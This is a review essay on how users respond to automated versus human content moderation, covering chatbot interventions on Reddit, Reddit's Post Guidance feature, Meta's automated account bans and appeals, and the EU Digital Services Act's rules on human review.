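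People saw artificial partners as less able to act intentionally than human partners, and as less responsible for what happened. They were also less generous towards artificial partners, for example sharing less money with them, and showed less guilt and less concern for moral standards. They trusted artificial and human partners about equally, and felt about as much control over their own actions with either.

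People therefore attributed less agency to an artificial partner, but their own sense of agency did not reliably change. This fits the explanation that bots got better results on Reddit because they are impersonal. It does little to explain the poorer results of team accounts, because being able to control a task shared with a robot is quite different from being able to get a post restored.

Lower guilt could also make people more willing to break rules that bots enforce. A user who respells a word to get past a filter has deceived nobody in particular, but one who does so after a volunteer has politely asked them to stop may feel bad about it. If so, people could be less angry at bots than at human moderators but evade them more often, and a survey that measured only anger would miss the evasion.

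### How far the results carry over

These experiments make it plausible that whether the enforcer is a human or an algorithm can affect how people respond, even when the decision is the same. They don't support a general prediction that bots will do better or worse than people. The effect seems to depend on whether the algorithm evaluates someone, whether it can judge the task, and whether a human enforcer could visibly have shown mercy.

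The participants were also unusually aware of who had made the decision. Choi and Chao excluded people who couldn't remember whether a manager or an AI had made it, or who failed to summarise the scenario. In the internship experiment, this removed 66 of 243 students. Reddit users who never look at the name on a removal notice resemble the excluded participants, so any effect of the name should be weaker on a real platform.

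Leaving a subreddit is easier than leaving a job. An employee who resents an algorithm still needs the salary, and can say "I'd think about quitting" in a survey without having to do it. A Reddit user can leave without telling anyone. The closest these experiments come to measuring whether users post less is the 20% fall in ideas under the AI, which conflicts with the Reddit finding that users kept up their posting better after a bot's notice. But the students had to stay for the full five minutes and couldn't take their ideas elsewhere.

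Locci and Massoni's game comes closest to showing whether people comply, because someone fined in one round can obey or break the rule in the next. Violations became less common over the rounds. But participants chose whether the computer or the observer would fine them, so differences in what they did next could reflect the kind of person who chose each punisher as well as the punisher's effect. Assigning the punisher at random and keeping the fines the same would let researchers use the next round's contributions to test whether people break fewer rules after a fine from a machine or from a person.

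## Bots that prompt, correct or argue with users

AutoModerator's removal notices are one-way messages, so users have little reason to think the bot has a mind. Other bots give advice, ask questions and reply to users. Any advantage bots have from seeming impersonal may disappear once they start a conversation.

### Advice from a robot

Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010) found in *The Dominant Robot* that threatening robots cause reactance, especially when their goals differ from the user's. A moderation bot's goals usually do differ, since the user wants the post to stay up.

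The same researchers later tested whether a robot's presence matters when the advice stays the same. In an online experiment, people read advice on saving energy with a washing machine. One group saw only the text, another also saw a still picture of a robot, and a third saw a short film clip of the robot. Both the picture and the film produced more reactance than the text alone. Controlling language also increased reactance.

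Giving a subreddit's bot a cartoon face might therefore make its notices more irritating. But the experiment only tested the effect of adding a robot to a text. It didn't compare a robot with a person, so it doesn't show whether bots have an advantage over human moderators.

Later robot experiments only partly support the earlier findings. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared a non-robot artificial agent with two robots. One robot had a face, speech and blinking eyes, and the other also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with emotion. More social cues caused more reactance, particularly among people who felt involved in the task. Users whose post has just been removed are likely to feel more involved than onlookers.

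In *Poker Face Influence* (2018), people played a decision-making game and received advice as text, from a robot with few social cues, or from the same robot with more. The robot with few cues provoked less reactance than either the text or the robot with more cues. *Polite But Boring* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) also cites an experiment by Ghazali and others on dietary advice, in which commands caused more reactance as text than when they came from a robot with non-verbal cues.

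The findings on a robot's apparent gender are even less consistent. *Poker Face Influence* found signs of lower reactance when the robot and the user differed in gender, while *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* concluded that it was lower when their genders matched. The second paper's overall averages support its conclusion only for men, whose reactance averaged 1.38 with a male robot and 1.49 with a female one. Women also showed less reactance to the male robot (1.53 against 1.63). These differences are small compared with the variation between people, so they are a poor basis for choosing a bot's persona.

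### Talking to users about toxic comments

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested chatbots on Reddit users who had just had a comment removed. They approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven subreddits took part, with 464,000 to 37 million members each. Users were eligible if Perspective, a model that scores text for toxicity, also rated the removed comment as toxic. The threshold was 0.7 when a person removed the comment and 0.85 when the removal was automatic.

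The researchers invited 7,393 users through the channel moderators use to contact people, and 893 agreed to take part without payment. They randomly assigned these users to a control group or to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT models. The study ran in two waves.

| Wave | Group | Participants | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | Control | 91 | No conversation |
| | Default | 106 | Explained why the comment was inappropriate |
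| | Narrative | 98 | Told stories about the dangers of toxic comments and the benefits of changing |
| | Norms | 101 | Referred to the subreddit's norms and rules |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Control | 249 | No conversation |
| | Productive conversations | 135 | Asked what makes online conversations productive |
| | Not proud | 113 | Asked about online behaviour the user wasn't proud of |

In the first wave, the chatbots began by quoting the removed comment and asking why the user had written it. Many users defended themselves. Some said the other person deserved it, and others said the bot didn't know enough context to judge. Users often found the bots condescending, including when the bots told stories or cited norms, and several disliked a bot telling them what to do. One user asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

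For the second wave, the researchers told the chatbots to be casual, avoid judging people and discuss online behaviour in general. The share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. However, the researchers also changed the invitation. In the first wave, they asked users to talk about their removed comment, and 20% agreed. In the second, they asked users how they interacted on Reddit, and 9% agreed. People who wanted to argue about the removal may have accepted the first invitation and ignored the second, so the changes can't all be attributed to the gentler style.

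Better conversations didn't lead to measurably better behaviour. Foote and colleagues compared users' comments in the four weeks before and after the removal, and found no significant difference between the chatbot and control groups in toxicity or number of comments. The groups also didn't differ significantly in whether users had further comments removed or, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended them.

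The chatbots' effect on further removals is uncertain. In the first wave, about 70% of the control group had another comment removed within four weeks. Talking to a chatbot lowered this by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 13.2 to a rise of 8.4. In the second wave, the estimate was a rise of 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.0 to a rise of 8.5. Combining the waves, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a fall of about 0.8 points, with an interval from a fall of 7 to a rise of 6. The chatbots probably didn't have a large effect, but they could have had a modest one in either direction.

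The control group also received the bot's invitation, which in the first wave told users that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic. Comparing the groups would miss any effect of this message itself, whether it annoyed people or led them to behave better. The experiment also excluded the 88% of invited users who didn't agree to take part, who may include those most hostile to bots.

The researchers suggest that the users who had good conversations may rarely have posted toxic comments anyway, so they had little room to improve. Users with a more toxic history were more likely to have hostile conversations, but the paper seems to exaggerate by how much. It reports that the predicted probability of hostility rises by 0.801 between users one standard deviation below average toxicity and users one above. That figure appears to be a rescaled coefficient, not a change in probability.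 The unscaled coefficient is 0.321 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, so a user who scored 0.2 higher than another would be only about six percentage points more likely to have a hostile conversation.

The chatbots stayed calm when users insulted them, and people who tried to provoke them often gave up. Other users confided in the chatbots about their loneliness or upbringing. Foote and colleagues think these users may have been more open with a bot than they would have been with a person, which fits Raveendhran and Fast's finding that people feel less judged by algorithms. But users who did feel judged by a chatbot often became hostile or left the conversation.

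### Blunt, polite and clumsy corrections

Cox and colleagues tested the style of a chatbot's corrections more directly. They asked 158 American participants to imagine being about to do something against advice, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants told a chatbot their plan, and it corrected them in one of three styles. In the direct style, it told them what not to do and what to do instead. In the polite style, it asked whether they had considered an alternative. In the third style, "verbal leakage", it let slip a disapproving remark, hesitated and then made a softer suggestion.

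Participants rated each message on seven-point scales for anger and perceived threat to freedom. One statement about freedom was "The message tried to pressure me."

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |

The polite chatbot provoked less anger and seemed less threatening than the other two. Each participant rated two messages, and the analysis treats the two ratings as if they came from different people, which overstates its precision. The differences in anger and threat are large enough to remain significant even if each person counts only once.

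Participants said the chatbot with verbal leakage seemed more human and had more personality, but it made them about as angry as the blunt one did. This fits the idea that people react worse when they think the sender has an opinion of them. But they may just have disliked the disapproval, which the polite version didn't contain. Some participants found the polite chatbot boring, though that matters less for a removal notice than for a health coach that people have to keep using.

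People would probably react more strongly on Reddit than these ratings suggest. Participants were only pretending to want the burger, and their average anger was well below the scale's midpoint of 4, even with the blunt chatbot. They were also talking to a "personal AI assistant" about a decision they could still make for themselves.

Neither this experiment nor the one on toxic comments compared the bot with a person doing the same thing. A volunteer who quoted a user's insult back at them and asked for an explanation might have caused more hostility than the chatbot did. These studies can therefore show that a bot's manner affects how people react, but not whether a bot works better than a person with the same manner.

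### Prompts before a post goes up

Moderators can avoid some of these conversations by telling users about a problem before they post. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* evaluates a Reddit feature that checks a draft against a subreddit's rules while the user writes it. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark. If the mark is missing, Post Guidance shows a message and blocks the post until the user adds it. Moderators can also set rules that only show a warning.

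The researchers, two of whom worked at Reddit, tested Post Guidance in the summer of 2023 in 33 subreddits that had chosen to take part and had each written at least two rules. Over 35 days, 97,616 people opened the form for writing a post on Reddit's desktop site. The researchers gave a random half of them the feature and followed both groups for 28 days. AutoModerator and the human moderators could still remove posts from either group.

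| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

Users with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but over 5% more of their posts stayed up (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 11.2%). AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer of their posts and comments, and other users reported their posts 9.4% less often. Removals by human moderators didn't change significantly.

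Most of the fall in removals came from users submitting fewer posts. The group with Post Guidance had about 8,200 fewer posts taken down, but only about 1,260 more that stayed up. It therefore submitted about 7,000 fewer posts, between five and six for every extra post that stayed up.

Some of the 7,000 missing submissions are probably second attempts that users no longer needed, and others are posts that people abandoned. Without Post Guidance, someone who forgets the question mark might lose the post and submit it again correctly, which counts as two submissions but only one surviving post. With Post Guidance, the same person fixes the title first and gets the same surviving post from one submission. The totals can't show how many of the missing submissions were of each kind.

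Post Guidance didn't significantly change how often people took part in the subreddit. The number of days they visited fell by 1.4% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to 0.1%), and the effects on voting and contributing were similarly small. The results were much the same for newcomers, defined as people who hadn't visited in the previous 90 days. This is encouraging, given how many new Wikipedia editors stopped editing after a revert.

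Among people who submitted a post, those with Post Guidance contributed on 29.5% more days. The researchers suggest that succeeding encouraged them. But Post Guidance may also have deterred the least committed people from submitting, so that those who still submitted were more committed on average than those who submitted without it. The result for all users doesn't have this problem, because it includes people who never submitted.

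### Revising a draft and losing a post

Under reactance theory, people might accept a prompt more easily than a removal because a removal takes away something they have already published, along with any replies, while a prompt blocks only one version of a post. In the photography subreddit, a user could delete the price from the title and still ask about the lens. Other members wouldn't see the mistake or a public notice under the post.

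An experiment by Sankaran and colleagues, which used videos of everyday apps, hints indirectly that leaving people a choice matters more than hiding the AI. Telling people that an app used AI had no significant effect on reactance (B = 0.04, p = 0.21), but the type of app did. Reactance was above average for social media filters (B = 0.27) and below average for navigation advice (B = −0.26). Drivers can ignore a suggested route, whereas social media users see only what is left after filtering. The apps also differed in many other ways, so the difference in reactance may not be due to choice.

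The Post Guidance experiment didn't test this explanation, because it didn't measure anger or perceived threat. It mostly compared automated enforcement before posting with automated enforcement afterwards. There was no human equivalent, and volunteers couldn't realistically check every draft as people typed.

Some prompts also flag problems that users can't fix by revising their drafts. In the experiment, when a draft contained words related to tech support, one rule warned the user that tech support was prohibited. Someone with a broken phone can't get around that by rewording the question, and rewording doesn't help with rules about account age either. A prompt saves these users from writing a post that will be removed, but they still can't take part.

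A prompt may discourage some users even more than a removal does. Users who don't notice a removal may carry on as if their post had succeeded, whereas a user whose draft is blocked finds out immediately. The researchers suggest this could be why participation didn't rise even though more posts survived.

Letting users revise their posts also makes it easier to evade the rules. If a prompt identifies a forbidden word, a user can add punctuation to it and try again. Among users who submitted a post, those with Post Guidance had 17.7% more removals by human moderators, which the researchers see as a sign of evasion. The increase could partly reflect that the users who remained were keener. Some users may also have fixed only the problem that AutoModerator would have caught, and human moderators then removed their posts for breaking other rules.

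## Wrong decisions, appeals and the demand for a human reviewer

Post Guidance can help someone who is about to break a rule, but not someone who loses a post or an account despite following the rules. These users want the platform to review the decision, and many want a human to do it. The best-known recent example is a long run of account suspensions on Facebook and Instagram in 2025 and 2026, which users widely blamed on AI.

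### Suspensions on Facebook and Instagram

More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about accounts that Meta had suspended. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. A woman in Eindhoven lost the account she had spent five years building for her dress shop. A man with stage four lung cancer lost access to his support groups for 12 days.

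Over 36,000 people signed a petition about Meta's account bans. They mainly complained that AI banned people unfairly and then handled their appeals. They could reach a person only by paying for a subscription, Meta Verified, and many who paid were still frustrated. In June, Meta admitted to a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. It did not comment on individual cases, though it often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them.

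In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI more to judge accounts and handle appeals. That month, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson runs an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that reported her case. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

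The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, heard similar complaints when it took its first case about an account ban. It received more than 750 valid public comments, many from users who said they couldn't appeal or never got an explanation. Many also thought the decisions had been automated, even on appeal. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the board upheld the ban on a man who had threatened a journalist, but criticised how Meta treats people who lose their accounts.

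Some users tried many ways to reach a human. Athenia Rodney, whose group JuneteenthNY lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material, sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the New York Times stepped in. Some of the board's commenters opened new accounts just to buy Meta Verified, which includes a support service, and then lost those accounts too, because Meta forbids banned users to open new ones. A study that measured resistance by counting further sanctions would classify them as repeat offenders.

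Hanson's rejection sounded about as final as a restriction can be, and the theory of absoluteness predicts that people will come to accept such restrictions. The tens of thousands of people who signed the petition clearly hadn't, but anyone who had accepted a ban would have had no reason to sign. The bans also weren't as final as they sounded, since a journalist's email could get them reversed.

### Whether software was to blame

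The clearest case of a software error lasted about 90 minutes. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action. In *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, Wallace (2026) reports that a Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and that "automated protections" had wrongly taken the account down. The software was therefore reacting to traffic, not to anything the coalition wrote.

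Meta said its older tools had imposed all five bans in the New York Times investigation. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on the same investigation, specifies that these were AI tools. This is good evidence that the original bans were automated, but it doesn't establish whether a human or a machine rejected the appeals. Notebookcheck reports that Meta says humans handle these decisions. According to Wallace, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, so an appeal that spring might have gone to a human or a model.

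Human reviewers also made mistakes. The BBC understood that a human moderator had double-checked the ban of a former London teacher and agreed with it, but about a month later Instagram restored his account and told him he had done nothing wrong. The Verge's *Adam Mosseri acknowledges ‘mistakes’ in Threads’ broken moderation* (2024) reports that in October 2024, after another series of mistaken removals, the head of Instagram blamed a broken tool that human reviewers were using. Hackers had taken over Rodney's accounts before Meta deleted them, so a careful person might have banned those accounts too.

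Automation therefore caused some of the mistakes, but nobody has established what share of the thousands that users complain about. Users who were never told whether a person or an automated system had made the decision inferred it from how quickly the decision came or from the lack of a reply.

Meta says its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catches 10% more violations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), employees who spoke to the Guardian were more worried about the number of mistakes, because software works so much faster, and said the AI struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both sides could be right, because the AI will make more mistakes in total if it makes over 15% more decisions than the people it replaces. For example, if human reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions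 wrong, the AI would get 87 wrong, and would reach 100 mistakes after about 1,150 decisions.

Blaming software also didn't stop people from suspecting a motive. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that many of the suspended accounts in Germany and elsewhere belonged to queer and progressive users, and that critics accused Meta of censorship. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign went to the electoral court over restrictions that Meta attributed to technical errors. The intention theory predicts less anger at a machine than at a person, but that difference may disappear once users decide that the company wanted the result.

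The Brazilian case also led to the kind of human review that ordinary users had been asking for. The measures Meta listed for the court included a human check within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

### Having an appeal

Being able to appeal may not make people feel better about an automated decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment on unfavourable moderation decisions. None of the appeals made people find the decision fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

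One reason may be that participants objected to more than the decision itself. In their appeals, they also questioned the purpose of moderating content, opposed automating it and complained that the whole system was inconsistent. Reconsidering one post doesn't answer those objections. In later workshops, described in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), users affected by moderation asked for representation, better communication and compassion, which go well beyond a second look at the case.

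The experiment measured perceptions, so it can't rule out that being able to appeal affects whether users keep posting. Being able to appeal is also different from winning an appeal. But users who could appeal didn't report feeling more in control, which is some evidence against the view that users withdraw because they have no way to influence a decision.

Disagreement with the decision may outweigh everything else, as it did for onlookers in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. The legitimacy scores they gave differed about four times as much between complete disagreement and complete agreement as between the highest- and lowest-rated decision-makers. Whether each post stayed up was random, so the effect is unlikely to arise only because trusting people agree more often.

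Participants didn't favour every human alternative to the algorithm. The jury of users scored only 0.13 points above the algorithm, with a standard error of 0.62, and 1.68 points below the experts. Some participants worried that jurors would apply their own beliefs. Of the 28 people who considered the algorithm the most trustworthy of the four options, only about two said their trust depended on being able to appeal to a human, though they were onlookers and had no decision of their own to appeal.

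### Wanting a person

A newer experiment, on hiring rather than moderation, asked people to imagine themselves as the target of the decision. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of AI hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied randomly in six features, including who made the decision and how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each change raised the probability of choosing a system, averaged over the other features.

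| Change to the system | Rise in probability |
|---|---|
| The AI suggests and a human decides, instead of the AI deciding alone | 0.287 |
| The AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest | 0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 0.156 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 0.129 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
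| An independent body audits the system for bias | 0.068 |

Involving a human mattered about as much as preventing two-thirds of the mistakes. The experiment can't separate the value of an appeal from the value of human involvement, because a human reviewed the appeals. It therefore doesn't show that an appeal matters less than who makes the decision. An appeal to a second AI would have been closer to what Meta's users complain about.

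Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.03 in either direction. If people value appeals because they correct mistakes, the value should have risen a lot, since three times as many people would need one. The value of having the option of a human from the start was similarly stable. The researchers couldn't rule out a larger change in the value of human involvement, but it didn't show the predicted rise either. They conclude that people may value fair procedures partly for their own sake, as procedural justice theory holds.

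Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, argue that people want a human reviewer because a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, participants with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. The same motive could also explain the hiring result. Applicants who want a favourable decision, deserved or not, would value a reviewer they could persuade, however accurate the system was. Banned users would have the same reason to prefer a human moderator, whether or not they deserved the ban.

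If people ask for a human reviewer because they want respect, a courteous reviewer who follows a strict checklist should still satisfy them. If they want to influence the decision, that reviewer should satisfy them little more than software would.

Who reviews a case may matter less to people once they have lost something. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. For someone like Hanson, whose income depended on her accounts, a correct answer from software within an hour might well have been better than one from a person after a month.

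### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates both the original decision and the appeal. Under Article 17, a platform that removes content or suspends an account must normally give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the law or rule the platform relied on, and how the user can challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether automated means detected the content or played a part in the decision. A user could therefore learn that software found a post and a person removed it, which the name on a Reddit notice doesn't show.

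Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free, although most small companies are exempt. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Users who still disagree can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21.

This falls short of what many of the petitioners want. Software can still suspend an account by itself and recommend an answer to the complaint. The Act doesn't require the platform to name the reviewer or let the user speak to them. If a reviewer approves hundreds of recommendations an hour, a person has formally taken part in each decision, but a user who gets a stock rejection may reasonably doubt that anyone did.

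The Oversight Board asks for less. Under its principles, companies should disclose the role of automation and prioritise human review in "edge cases". The Board made no formal recommendations to Meta because the case was a pilot.

The Act also makes platforms publish the number of complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. Readers can easily mistake the reversal rate for the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 40 of the wronged users and 60 of the others appeal, and the reviewers get every case right, the reversal rate is 40%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. If most of the wronged users don't appeal because they think nobody will read their appeals, the number of reversals falls and the system looks more accurate than it is.

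Meta has begun to publish a more direct measure called enforcement precision, the share of its removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in those three months. If Meta had removed 0.5% of 200 billion pieces, for example, that would be a billion removals, and ten million of them would be mistakes even at 99% precision.

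### Would an appeal keep users posting?

On Reddit, posting fell most after notices from team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggested that users withdrew because appealing to a faceless team seemed pointless. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, by Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, similarly describes platforms as "faceless bureaucracies" whose unexplained decisions breed resentment. If they are right, the lack of an appeal drives users away, and the enforcer's name matters mainly because users take it as a sign of whether anyone will listen.

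The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments on hiring and on human review show that people want a human, but they don't show that people leave when they can't have one. The experiment on appeals to Facebook found no gain even in users' sense of control. The suspensions don't settle the question, because suspended users can't post and those who complained were mostly trying to get back in. People who simply moved to another platform had little reason to contact the BBC.

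A better test would use removed posts, because users who lose a post can still decide whether to stay. Researchers could randomly vary the name on the notice and whether it offers an appeal, and count how many users stop posting. Suppose that without an appeal, 30% stop after a notice from a team account and 20% after one from a named moderator. If offering the same appeal lowers both figures to 15%, the lack of an appeal explained the gap. If they fall to 25% and 15%, appeals help but the name still matters. Randomly assigning the appeals to a person or an AI, with the same decisions and waiting time, would show whether users need a human reviewer or would accept an answer from either.

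Meta's move to AI review may already have created a rougher version of this experiment. EU law requires human supervision of complaints, while many other countries have no such rule. Researchers with access to Meta's data could measure the share of users still posting a month after appealing against a removal, and compare how it changed in the EU and elsewhere.

The comparison would work only if no other change at the time affected Europe differently from elsewhere. European users would also have to know that a person was supervising their appeals. If they didn't, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of better or worse decisions rather than of being heard by a human.
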